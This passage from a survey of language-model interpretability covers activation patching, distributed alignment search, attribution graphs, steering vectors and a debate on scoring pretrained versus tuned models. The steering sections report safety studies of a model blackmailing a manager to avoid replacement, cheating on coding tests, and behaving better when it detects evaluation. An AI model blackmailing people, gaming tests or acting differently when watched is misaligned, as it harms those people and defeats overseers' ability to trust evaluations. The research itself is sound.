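| What they swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
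| learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| same direction, without the part the MLP's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| same direction, without the part the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model give the right answer, but swapping only its component along one direction had a large effect the other way. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. The matrix reduces 3,072 dimensions to 768, so at least three quarters of the input dimensions are lost, which leaves many possible directions like this. The direction in the residual stream lost little of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed the part that doesn't influence where the name-copying heads attend. They also found other evidence that the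 model uses this direction.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard these as discoveries about distributed representations. They argue that the same check would also classify the third number in the toy network as an illusion, although everyone agrees that it carries the signal. When they remove the part of its direction that has no effect on the output and swap along what remains, the output is only 1.8 instead of 5.

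That calculation doesn't rescale the shortened vector to length 1, which the swap formula requires. If we rescale it, the output is 5. But the output is also 5 if we start from the supposedly illusory direction, because the toy network has only one output and the same direction remains in both cases, so the check can't distinguish the two directions in this network. This is a weakness of the toy example, and we can't infer much from it about GPT-2, where the check did distinguish them.

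Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 result. The direction in the MLP changed only about 4% of answers, compared with about 70% in their own test of the residual stream, so they say the method failed to find anything in the MLP. They also criticise another experiment, on stored facts, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction might just make the model return the source's answer and fail on any other pair.

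The two groups agree on most of the mathematics, and Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). The groups mainly disagree about what a successful swap means. In this case, swapping the whole activation seems to settle whether the model uses the representation. On real inputs, the MLP as a whole doesn't pass on information about the order of the names in a way that favours the wrong answer. It might contain two signals that cancel out, but then neither explains the model's usual answer by itself.

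### When part of an activation does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz show that results like this are common and explain why. If a researcher splits an activation into orthogonal parts, the effects of swapping each part add up to roughly the effect of swapping the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if swapping the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

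Suppose two inputs give activations that differ by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the activation's two numbers. Swapping the whole activation changes the output by 1. Swapping only along a learned direction at 22.5 degrees, roughly (0.92, 0.38), changes the activation by about (0.85, 0.35) and the output by 1.21. The rest of the difference, (0.15, −0.35), would change the output by −0.21. The learned swap has a larger effect than the full swap only because it changes the second number, which is the same for both inputs.

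They tested this in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. When they trained distributed alignment search with the usual cross-entropy loss on the final activation, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole activation in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. Its median effect was 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed only the training objective, so that it rewarded matching the total effect instead of exceeding it, the median result was within 3% of the total effect. Most of the excess therefore comes from the training objective rather than from how the model works.

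In six smaller models, swapping along the learned direction also had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places inside the network. At 4,300 places, it changed the output even though swapping the whole activation did not significantly shift the output the same way. Most of these effects were small, but they could lead a researcher to conclude that the model uses information in a place where it doesn't.

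CausalGym ranks distributed alignment search first, with a median score two to three times that of swapping the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the benchmark's code mixed up token positions in 19 of its 29 tasks. With the error fixed, simpler methods such as linear probes scored close to swapping the whole activation, and distributed alignment search still scored higher. This does not show that distributed alignment search isolates the property better, because in most model sizes it did no better than swapping the whole activation once the benchmark subtracted its scores on tasks with arbitrary labels.

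*RAVEL* and a newer benchmark called MIB mostly count changed answers, which hides some of this excess but doesn't remove it. In about half of the cases where the learned direction had too large an effect on the final activation, it also changed significantly more answers than swapping the whole activation did. Testing on new pairs of the same kind doesn't remove the excess either, because a direction can have too large an effect on every pair.

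Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of swapping the whole activation alongside any learned effect. This comparison takes little compute and would have flagged the MLP direction in GPT-2, but it doesn't show whether a direction is the right one. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues support with other evidence also has a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% compared with 123.6%). When a direction's effect exceeds that of the whole activation, the size of the effect is misleading, and a researcher needs separate evidence about what the direction represents.

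### Alignments that can match anything

Distributed alignment search normally looks for linear directions and subspaces. Models might store some variables in more complicated ways, which is a reason to let the method learn a non-linear map from activations to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the test becomes almost meaningless if the map is unrestricted. Under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, there is a map that matches one to the other.

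The addition example shows roughly why. The proof assumes that every input gives a different activation, so a flexible enough map can convert the activation for 4 + 5 + 6 into "partial sum 9, third number 6". After the swap, the map has to convert "partial sum 9, third number 3" back into an activation, and it can return any activation that makes the network output 12. The network then passes every test, even if it never computes a partial sum, because the map has done the addition.

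The proof also assumes that the network can produce every possible output from each layer, and that its layers can follow the order of the algorithm's steps. Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable in practice. But the proof only shows that a suitable map exists, and gradient descent might not find it.

To check this, they trained non-linear maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, again using sentences about two people and an object. The algorithm's single variable recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. The maps reached almost 100% interchange intervention accuracy in randomly initialized models of every size, which could not do the task at all. With linear maps, accuracy came close to 100% only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and it rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance on the task.

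These maps did well on test sentences that were not in their training data. But when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy was low. Testing with new names is therefore a good way to catch a map that has memorised its training data, though a map could still pass by learning a general rule that the network doesn't use.

The method therefore needs an assumption about how the network encodes information. Most researchers assume that each variable occupies a linear subspace. If they are wrong, a linear search might miss a variable that the model uses. If they allow more complicated maps, they need some limit on complexity, and nobody has found a principled way to set it. Complex probes raise the same problem, and testing by intervention doesn't solve it. Sutter and colleagues suggest deciding case by case.

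In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) give some reason to expect linear encoding in language models. The unembedding matrix and the part of an attention head that copies information are both linear, so a property that reaches the output through one of them has to affect the activation along the same directions in every context. To test this, they trained a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic and replaced its linear output step with a non-linear one. In some runs, the model got about 95% of answers right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%.

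This argument is weaker for the middle of a model, because it applies only to properties that a linear step reads, and MLPs apply a non-linear function to what they read. However, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that researchers had found no variable that a pretrained large language model both uses and encodes non-linearly, although some variables need several linear dimensions. Small recurrent networks do encode some variables non-linearly. The lack of examples from large models is only modest evidence of linear encoding, since most searches look for linear structure.

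### Attribution graphs

Causal abstraction requires a hypothesis before the experiment begins, and an attribution graph can suggest one. The graph traces how a model arrives at one output for one prompt. Its nodes represent the input tokens, the active features inside the model and the possible next tokens. An edge between two nodes shows how much the earlier one contributes to the later one.

The features usually come from a second network, which is trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Barez and colleagues class this approach as circuit discovery with a replacement model. To draw the graph, researchers run the prompt and hold the attention weights and the rescaling of activations at their values from that run, so that the contributions to each feature add up. If a feature for "Dallas" has an activation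 of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a feature for "Texas", the edge between them is 3. Researchers add extra nodes to represent the second network's errors, and remove nodes and edges that contribute little.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic drew such a graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku as it named the capital of the state containing Dallas. One path led from "Dallas" to features for Texas and then to "Austin". This suggests the model first works out the state and then its capital. The graph also had a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so it didn't show how much the answer depended on the step through Texas.

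The researchers checked this by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the Texas features made "Austin" less likely. When they replaced those features with ones for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is an interchange intervention on the state, and "Sacramento" is the answer the two-step algorithm predicts.

Such checks are essential because the graph describes the replacement, which might reach the same answer as the model in a different way. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by using the model's own MLP neurons as nodes. Arora and colleagues found that these neurons give similarly sparse circuits.

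Because attention is held fixed, the graph also can't show why a head attended to one word rather than another. This may matter little for some tasks. In the six small models that Tanyel and Ayvaz studied, swaps of whole activations kept about 90% of their total effect when attention was held at its original values. But if a model's output depends mainly on where it attends, the graph will leave out the most important step. A graph also covers only one prompt. Given a prompt about a different city, the model might name the state's capital without representing the state.

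## Adding a direction to a model's activations

Activation patching can only give an activation values that the model computed for some other input. Steering removes that limit. A researcher chooses a direction, decides how hard to push, and adds the result to the model's activations while it runs:

steered activation = activation + strength × direction

A positive strength pushes the activation towards some property, and a negative one pushes it away. Steering doesn't need a matching second prompt, so researchers can use it on long tasks, such as reading a company's emails and deciding what to do. But steering can easily produce activations that no real text would produce.

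### Finding and scaling a direction

A standard way to find a direction is to average the activations for texts that have a property, average them for texts that don't, and subtract one average from the other. This cancels out what the two groups have in common but keeps everything that differs between them. If the northern cities in a dataset are also colder, the direction for latitude will include temperature.

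A researcher can also use the weights of a linear probe as the direction. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, give a formula for the push that makes the probe read a chosen value:

push = (target value − current value) / (sum of squared weights) × weights

In the earlier two-number example, a probe with weights (7.2, 9.6) gives each city's latitude, and the squares of its weights add up to 144. To move Nairobi from the equator to 60 degrees north, we add 60/144 × (7.2, 9.6) = (3, 4) to its activations, which changes them from (4, −3) to (7, 1). Swapping in Oslo's latitude gave the same result.

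Directions can also come from the features of a sparse autoencoder, as in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026). The researcher doesn't have to choose the property before training the autoencoder, but does have to work out what each feature stands for, and may get it wrong.

To make strengths comparable, researchers often express them as a fraction of the average length of the model's activation vectors. If that length is 100, a strength of 0.05 means adding a vector of length 5. They then measure how much adding the vector changes the probability of a word, or how often the model's responses show some behaviour.

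### Responding to a direction and relying on it

If adding a direction changes the output as expected, this shows that the model can respond to the direction, but not that it relies on it in ordinary runs. Some additions would have the expected effect in any model. For example, adding enough of the unembedding matrix's column for "banana" to the final activation will make a model output "banana".

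In the earlier three-word example, the logits were 6 for "Louisiana", 4 for "France" and 0 for "banana". Adding a direction that raises the "banana" logit to 8 and leaves the others unchanged gives "banana" a probability of 87%. The model then completes "New Orleans is in" with "banana", but this is not evidence of how it normally locates cities.

A model can respond to an added direction that it doesn't normally rely on. One way to make the test more informative about normal use is to keep the push within the range that the direction covers on ordinary text. A push can be small compared with the whole activation and still be far outside this range. If an activation of 8,192 numbers spread its length evenly over all directions, its size along any one of them would typically be about 1% of the total (1/√8192), so a push of 5% (a strength of 0.05) would be several times the normal value. Real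 activations vary much more along some directions than others, so the researcher has to measure the range for the direction being tested. Very large pushes can break the model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some combinations of layer and strength.

Researchers should also try random directions of the same length, since these can change behaviour too. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a probe's direction to steer an OLMo model's output towards or away from a category labelled "social". At one strength, a random direction lowered the score for this category by 6.6 percentage points on its own. The choice of baseline changes which push looks stronger:

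| Compared with | Push towards "social" | Push away from "social" |
|---|---|---|
| no steering | +17.1 points | −24.4 points |
| random direction | +23.7 points | −17.8 points |

A single random direction is a limited control, because another one might have a different effect. Random directions also can't show whether the effect of steering is specific to one concept. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, steering GPT-OSS-20b with features related to scheming made it show more awareness of being evaluated, but features related to sycophancy had a similar effect. From the first result alone, a researcher might have concluded that the model links tests with scheming in particular.

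Testing several positive and negative strengths is also useful. An effect that grows gradually with the strength and reverses when the sign does is less likely to come from general damage. But the "banana" push would do the same, so a graded effect is not enough to show that the model uses the representation.

The most direct way to check whether a model relies on a direction is to remove it, by fixing the activation's component along that direction at its average value. If the model relies on the direction, its ordinary answers should change, unless it has a backup mechanism. Steering with a negative strength is a different test because it can push a component that was already at zero to a value that means the opposite.

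### Editing the board in an Othello model

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) carried out the kind of edit that Goldstein and Levinstein describe. Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board. Each move has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs, and trapped discs change colour. The model was given only the lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal moves, without the rules or the board.

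The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To check whether it had memorised games, another version was trained without any games that started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on the test games was still only 0.02%.

A nonlinear probe could predict the state of each square with an error rate as low as 1.7%. It doesn't provide one fixed direction to add, so Li and colleagues calculated a new direction for each activation. They chose a square to change, found the direction that most quickly moved the probe's output toward the new board, took a small step along it, and repeated this. They edited the activation at the last move in five successive layers.

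They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had ten legal moves, they took the model's top ten predictions and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves they left out. They did this for 1,000 boards that can occur in a legal game and 1,000 that can't:

| Type of board | Average errors with the original predictions | Average errors after the edit |
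|---|---|---|
| can occur in a game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| can't occur in a game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

This is strong evidence that later layers respond to the board, because a random change to the activations would be very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves for a board with one square changed. The result also weakens the objection that the model stores only the list of moves and the probe works out the board. No list of legal moves leads to the boards in the second row, yet the model's predictions fitted those boards about as well.

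There is also some evidence that the model relies on its representation of the board in ordinary games. Li and colleagues edited one square at a time and measured how much each edit changed the probability of the model's top move. In the model trained on random games, almost all the squares with a large effect were ones that made the move legal. In a model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect if it had learned some strategy.

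In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the square's original colour because attention still brought in information from earlier positions, which the researchers hadn't edited. So they had to repeat the edit in later layers. Editing only one layer might have had little effect, even though the model uses its representation of the board.

Later studies mostly extend what researchers can read from such models. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports a linear representation of the board in the same network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. This result makes it more likely that board representations are common in such models, but it isn't evidence that all seven models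 use them.

### Moving a country-to-capital vector between prompts

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, tested a direction in GPT2-Medium, a 24-layer model trained on ordinary text. They gave the model one example of a country and its capital, then asked for the capital of Poland. They applied the unembedding matrix to the activation after each layer, as if that layer were the last, to see which word ranked highest. The top word was "Poland" until layer 19, where the MLP's output changed it to "Warsaw".

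They saved that output and inserted it into prompts that had nothing to do with capitals, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times and cut off before the last "China". Normally the model would continue the pattern with "China". If the saved vector means something like "give the capital", the model should say "Beijing" instead. They replaced the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23 with saved vectors, and did the same for two other tasks:

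| Task | Correct answer became the top word | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| country to capital | 21.3% | about 37% |
| lower case to upper case | 53.5% | about 4% |
| present to past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

On average, the capital rose from about 10th to 3rd place among the possible next words. Merullo and colleagues think the intervention failed so often for capitals because the model only weakly associated some countries with their capitals. When it failed, the top word usually remained the country, but sometimes the model named the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

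The rise in rank still suggests that one vector works for many countries. But the comparison was with normal runs, in which the MLPs worked as usual, so the intervention both added the vector and removed whatever those MLPs would have contributed.

A further test with the upper-case vector separates these two effects. The model had to answer with a capitalised colour name, which it did 41% of the time. Removing roughly the top third of its MLPs reduced accuracy to 4.5%. Adding the fixed vector in their place recovered most of the lost accuracy, bringing it to 29.5%, and subtracting the vector lowered accuracy to zero.

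Merullo and colleagues also tested whether models need these MLPs in ordinary runs. They removed 24 MLPs from the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM and measured its accuracy on two versions of the colour task. Accuracy fell by 17% when the model could copy the answer from the prompt, and by 73%, to 1%, when it had to change the first letter to upper case. The MLPs clearly matter for the second version, but removing them deletes much more than one vector. The vectors for capitals and past tense also worked less well in another model, GPT-J, so the mechanism may not be the same everywhere.

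### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, steered a production model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had it write 1,200 stories about characters with that emotion. To get a vector for an emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text, because these had sometimes affected the readings.

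One of their tests puts the model in the role of a company's email assistant. It learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the manager in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of the model, because the final version recognised the test too often to ever commit blackmail. Without steering, the earlier version blackmailed the manager in 22% of runs. Pushes with a strength of 0.05 changed this a lot:

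| Vector | Blackmail when added | Blackmail when subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| "desperate" | 72% | 0% |
| "calm" | 0% | 66% |

They also gave the model seven coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As the strength of the "desperate" vector rose from −0.1 to +0.1, the model's cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70% of runs. In one of these tasks, steering towards desperation made the model cheat every time, with no visible sign of emotion in what it wrote.

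In the main comparisons with other emotions, the "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail, so the increase from "desperate" doesn't come from negative emotion in general. These reductions also make the drop to 0% less informative than the rise to 72%, since blackmail takes planning, which many different vectors might disrupt. With the "angry" vector, for example, blackmail peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then declined, because at high strengths the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as a threat.

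Unsteered runs also provide some evidence. Across six versions of the scenario, with 50 runs each, the "desperate" reading was generally higher in versions where blackmail was more common. Together, these results make it plausible that the model relies on the direction in this scenario. Removing only the activation's normal variation along "desperate" would test this more directly than subtracting a fixed amount. Sofroniew and colleagues say that none of this shows that the model feels anything.

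### Steering against awareness of being tested

Developers also steer models in safety tests, because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic found directions for test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using both sparse autoencoder features and pairs of contrasting prompts. Steering against these directions made the model mention tests less often and sometimes misbehave more. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* gives the change in the rate of misaligned behaviour as 0% to 8%.

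One explanation is that the model had behaved well partly because it detected the test. Another is that the added direction damaged whatever normally keeps the model from misbehaving. Control directions can help distinguish these explanations, but the results differ between models. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card, a report that accompanies a new model, in which random controls and other vectors had much smaller effects than the test-awareness vector. But gentic.news summarises a replication on the open-weight model GLM-5 in which vectors made from unrelated contrasts changed the blackmail rate about as much as the test-awareness vectors did. If that summary is accurate, the change in GLM-5's behaviour is weak evidence about whether it uses test awareness.

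A vector made by subtracting one concept from another could work by pushing the model towards the first concept or away from the second. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* tests whether a vector causes bad behaviour by pushing the model towards "an automated system will grade this" or away from "a human will review this". It compares the original vector with one for human grading. Steering towards the human grader reduced misaligned behaviour with both vectors, so the concept of human review probably contributes to the original vector's effect.

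Researchers can judge a steering method more easily on a model whose behaviour they have trained in themselves. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints, a kind of optional label, to its Python code during evaluations but not in real use. A steering vector made it act during an evaluation as if it were in real use. A similar study, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), used a model trained to produce a marker in its output as a sign of test awareness. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker's frequency to nearly zero on every dataset, and steering vectors were less effective.

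### When reading and steering disagree

Prompting also did better in a wider comparison. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods of pushing four models towards chosen topics in their answers to 210 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a joke. The researchers measured how often the topic appeared and had another model rate the text's coherence. Steering often made the text less coherent, and prompting gave a better balance between including the topic and staying coherent. The paper notes that AxBench, a separate benchmark of steering methods, found similar results.

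The model may still use the steered directions. A prompt changes activations at many layers and positions, as text normally does, and a single vector only crudely approximates those changes.

Lenses, which translate activations into scores for words, worked best for simple topics among the methods that change activations directly. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that probes did worse because they had learned accidental correlations, and that sparse autoencoders did worse because many of their features had wrong labels. But lenses also have an advantage because their directions come from the unembedding matrix, so pushing along them is much like the "banana" push. A direction can therefore steer a model well without being part of how the model normally reaches its answer.

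Reading and steering sometimes agree. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering tends to work better when the activations for two opposite behaviours are further apart along the vector, relative to their spread. It also tends to work better when the differences within pairs of examples point in similar directions. The steering vector is the average of these differences, so if two pairs differ by (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector is (0.5, 0.5), which matches neither difference well.

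Sofroniew and colleagues found a closer agreement when they asked Claude to choose between 64 activities. They first measured how strongly each emotion's reading correlated with the model's preferences, then steered with 35 of the emotion vectors. These correlations and the effects of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with each other. For example, "blissful" readings were higher for activities the model preferred, and adding the "blissful" vector made it prefer an activity more.

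Agreement like this is much better evidence than a successful push alone, because we wouldn't expect a direction that only forces an output to predict ordinary behaviour so well. But these pushes had a strength of 0.5, ten times that of the blackmail pushes in the table. A property that correlates with the emotion could also produce this agreement.

The opposite case is a direction that reads well but doesn't steer. Bhardwaj and colleagues studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. They distinguish three properties that a signal can have:

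- **Weak decodability:** a linear probe reads the signal on new examples of the same kind as its training data.
- **Strong decodability:** the same probe still reads it correctly when the researcher changes what it depends on, such as the instruction.
- **Steerability:** editing the signal makes the model act as it would if the input had really changed.

They measured task progress as the share of a task that remains. A probe on the first layer predicted it with an R² of 0.95. But the probe's predictions hardly changed when they replaced "put the pear onto the plate" with "put the apple onto the plate" and kept the images the same. It was probably predicting progress from the images alone, regardless of the instruction. A probe trained on a later layer, with examples of changed instructions, did respond to the change, but its R² on ordinary runs was only 0.33.

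Bhardwaj and colleagues then shifted the first layer's activations along the first probe's direction by the equivalent of a fifth of the task. Probes on later layers showed no change in progress, and the robot's actions did not match those from later in the task. They conclude that the model's task progress is readable but not steerable.

This is good evidence that later layers don't compute progress from that direction in the first layer, but weaker evidence that the model doesn't use task progress at all. The experiment added the direction that had failed the instruction test, not the later-layer direction that had passed it. It also changed only one layer, and later layers might have recomputed progress from the images. In the Othello model, too, a later layer undid the first edit, and Li and colleagues got their result by editing five layers.

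## What counts as success for a pretrained model and for a tuned one

An intervention can show that a model's output depends on part of an activation. To decide whether the model uses that part to do its task, a researcher usually also has to judge whether the intervention made the output better or worse. Iwan Williams argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that the right way to judge this depends on the model's training, which would mean that the same answer can be a success for a pretrained model and a failure for a tuned one.

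### The argument from training history

Williams is responding to a worry about models that process only text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate it with two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who message each other through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the connection and answers one of the speakers itself. Its replies may be sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut and seems to have no way of connecting the signal for "coconut" with coconuts.

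A language model is in a similar position. If its task is only to produce text, its success might depend on how well its activations match patterns in writing about Europe, and not on how well they match Europe. Williams therefore starts by asking what the task is. The argument has five steps:

1. A model uses the match between an internal structure and something outside it only if the match helps explain the model's success at a task.
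2. Success is whatever stabilised the model's behaviour during training.
3. Pretraining stabilises probable continuations of text, whether or not they are true.
4. RLHF stabilises answers partly because raters find them true and appropriate.
5. Researchers should therefore score a pretrained model's outputs by their probability, and a tuned model's outputs by their truth and appropriateness.

The first step is the condition of success relevance. Yetman rejects this condition, but Williams finds that philosophers who base representation on structural correspondence broadly accept it.

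The link between success and training comes from Shea's theory, in which three processes can stabilise behaviour: natural selection, a behaviour's contribution to an individual's survival, and learning from feedback. For example, frogs snap at small black flying things, some of which are not flies. They do this because many of those things were nutritious flies, not because they were small and black. So a frog succeeds when it catches a fly and fails when it catches something else, even though it does the same thing both times.

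Williams applies this reasoning to machine learning. The pretraining loss compares the model's prediction with the token that came next. True continuations are often probable, but the loss does not measure truth separately, so training makes the model more likely to produce the most probable continuation even when it is false. In RLHF, by contrast, developers may ask raters to judge how helpful, honest and harmless an answer is. Raters reject some answers because they are false, so an answer's falsehood itself helps change the model's behaviour.

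### When Poland moves its capital

To illustrate the difference, Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard the news, and most still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". A model that hasn't been retrained does the same. It now fails if its task is to name the capital, but still succeeds if its task is to predict what people write.

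We can add some numbers to see how this affects an experiment. Suppose 95% of people still write "Warsaw", 5% write "Kraków", and the model's probabilities match these shares. A researcher edits the activation that seems to represent Poland's capital so that it matches the new facts, and the two probabilities swap:

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Warsaw" | 95% | 5% |
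| Average loss on what people write | 0.20 | 2.85 |
| Is the most likely answer true? | no | yes |

The edit brought the activation closer to the facts. This improved a tuned model's answer, which is some evidence that the model's success depends on matching the actual capital. The same edit made a pretrained model's output much worse, which suggests that its success depends on matching what people write. The activations and the change in the output could be identical in both cases.

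The measure of success for a pretrained model is also less definite than it looks, because people's writing changes. Once the news spreads, "Warsaw" becomes an improbable completion in new text but remains a probable one in the training text. If success depends on the model's training history, a researcher should measure the loss on held-out text from the same sources and period as the training text. A higher loss on this year's news may only reflect changes in the world since then.

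A model scored on how well it predicts text may still represent more than text. Williams imagines a pretrained model continuing a passage by someone who is bad at geography. The model might start from the actual capital and shift its answer towards a typical mistake, in which case it would be using facts about the world to predict false sentences. It might instead rely directly on which words people write together. A researcher needs further interventions to distinguish these two possibilities.

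### Whether history should decide

Harding avoids these questions by stipulating the task. Harding sees a difficulty in relying on training history, because a model can learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, and it's unclear whether this stabilises behaviour in the relevant sense.

Harding also points out that selection acts on whole populations of models, because less successful ones soon fall out of use. This makes the line between pretraining and tuning harder to draw. Suppose a developer pretrains ten models, tests them on factual questions, and keeps the most accurate one. No rater's feedback changed its weights, but the truth of its answers helps explain why it still exists. Williams could reply that the selection explains why we have this model, not why it has its particular dispositions. But evolution also works by keeping some individuals and not others,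 and Shea's theory counts that as a source of function.

A more general objection is that identical networks can have different standards of success if their histories differ. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) defend a theory that also relies on training history, and they consider two extreme cases. In one, a developer fills a network with random weights that happen to equal those of a fully trained model. They hold that its states represent nothing, because no learning process gave them a function. Its answers might look correct to us, but there would be no objective basis for calling some successes and others failures, though even brief fine-tuning would start to provide one.

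In the other case, two networks end up with the same weights, one through pretraining and tuning and the other by chance through pretraining alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the second network lacks any representational content that the first gained from tuning. Every intervention would have the same effect in both networks, but on Williams's view a researcher should score the effects differently.

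This is less strange once we distinguish causal sensitivity from success relevance. Later layers respond to the same structures in both networks, so anyone who only wants to predict or control what the networks do can treat them alike. Their histories matter only for deciding which outputs count as mistakes. But the objection shows that nobody can work out the right measure of success from the weights alone.

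A more realistic version of the problem arises when a developer trains one model on another's answers. In 2023, researchers at Stanford made Alpaca by training Meta's pretrained LLaMA 7B on about 52,000 examples generated by text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with RLHF. Alpaca learned by predicting the tokens of that model's answers, with no raters or reward model of its own.

Alpaca was trained only to predict the OpenAI model's words. By Williams's reasoning about pretraining, we should therefore score Alpaca by the probability of its outputs, even where it gives the same answers as a model that we score by truth. Truth may have influenced Alpaca's training indirectly, if the OpenAI model gave many true answers because raters had rewarded them. But that would not distinguish Alpaca from an ordinary pretrained model, since encyclopedia authors and editors also keep many sentences because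 they are true.

The reply therefore weakens the contrast between pretraining and RLHF that it was meant to defend. It seems better to look at cases where the two standards conflict. When the OpenAI model gave a wrong answer, Alpaca's training reinforced it as strongly as a correct one. If a structure in Alpaca helps it reproduce those errors, the structure helps with what the training rewarded, and a researcher who scores Alpaca only on whether its answers are true will miss this.

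### Whether pretraining can reward facts about the world

Williams treats producing probable text as the only thing that pretraining rewards. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that this is the model's immediate, or "proximate", function. But they argue that some of its internal states may also acquire an ultimate function, such as tracking a fact about the world, because tracking it helps the model predict text. Similarly, a heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts helped their owners survive by pumping it.

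Coelho Mollo and Millière argue mainly that a model that tracks the facts behind the text needs to store much less than one that memorises sentences, because people can express the same fact in a huge number of ways. Suppose there are 200 countries and 1,000 ways to ask for a capital. Memorising every completion takes 200,000 entries, while storing 200 capitals and 1,000 sentence patterns takes 1,200. They connect this to a proof that minimising the next-token loss is equivalent to finding the most efficient compression of the text. They expect the best compression of complex data to follow the causal structure that produced it.

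Their clearest example is the Othello model. Editing its internal record of the game changed its predicted moves to suit the new board. They say the record's function is to track the state of the game, so whether it is accurate depends on the game itself. They expect this only in limited domains, because games have fixed rules and most text does not.

They also suggest that a prompt can give a pretrained model a standard for success. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples of colour names with the numbers that specify those colours on a screen, then asked for the numbers of other colours. A correct answer depends on the colour itself, not only on how people use its name. If learning from a prompt counts as learning, the model briefly has a task in which success is judged against something outside language.

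Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that the prediction task concerns only relations between words, so it can't give a model functions that involve the world. He has since modified his view, but Grindrod (2024) defends the earlier one in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. Grindrod imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. The model could become very good at predicting this language and produce new text that fits its patterns. So success at prediction doesn't require a connection to the world.

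This shows that good prediction alone is not enough for a function that involves the world. It is weaker evidence about models that learn from ordinary text, because people who write about Poland, for example, are usually responding, directly or indirectly, to facts about Poland. An artificial language with no reference gives a model no such facts to track. Grindrod still thinks the words in the models' outputs can get their meaning from the existing language, whether or not the models' internal states represent anything.

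The efficiency argument has a different weakness, as the Kraków case shows. The fact that best compresses the text is the one that explains what people write. This is normally the actual capital, but just after the capital moves, it is the city people believe to be the capital. A model could save the same amount of storage by tracking either. The Othello example can't show which one a model would track, because every list of legal moves in its training data fits exactly one current board, so the text always matches the actual state of the game.

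Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore give good reason to expect pretrained models to contain structures that match the world, but less reason to change how we score the models' outputs. Even if a state's ultimate function is to track capitals, it acquired that function by making text easier to predict, and the loss still measures whether it helped.

### Features that help with later tokens

Pretraining rewards activations that help predict later tokens as well as the next one. The loss for a text includes a term for every position, and attention carries information forward, so an activation can lower the loss many tokens later. Gradients from those later losses also update the weights that produced the activation.

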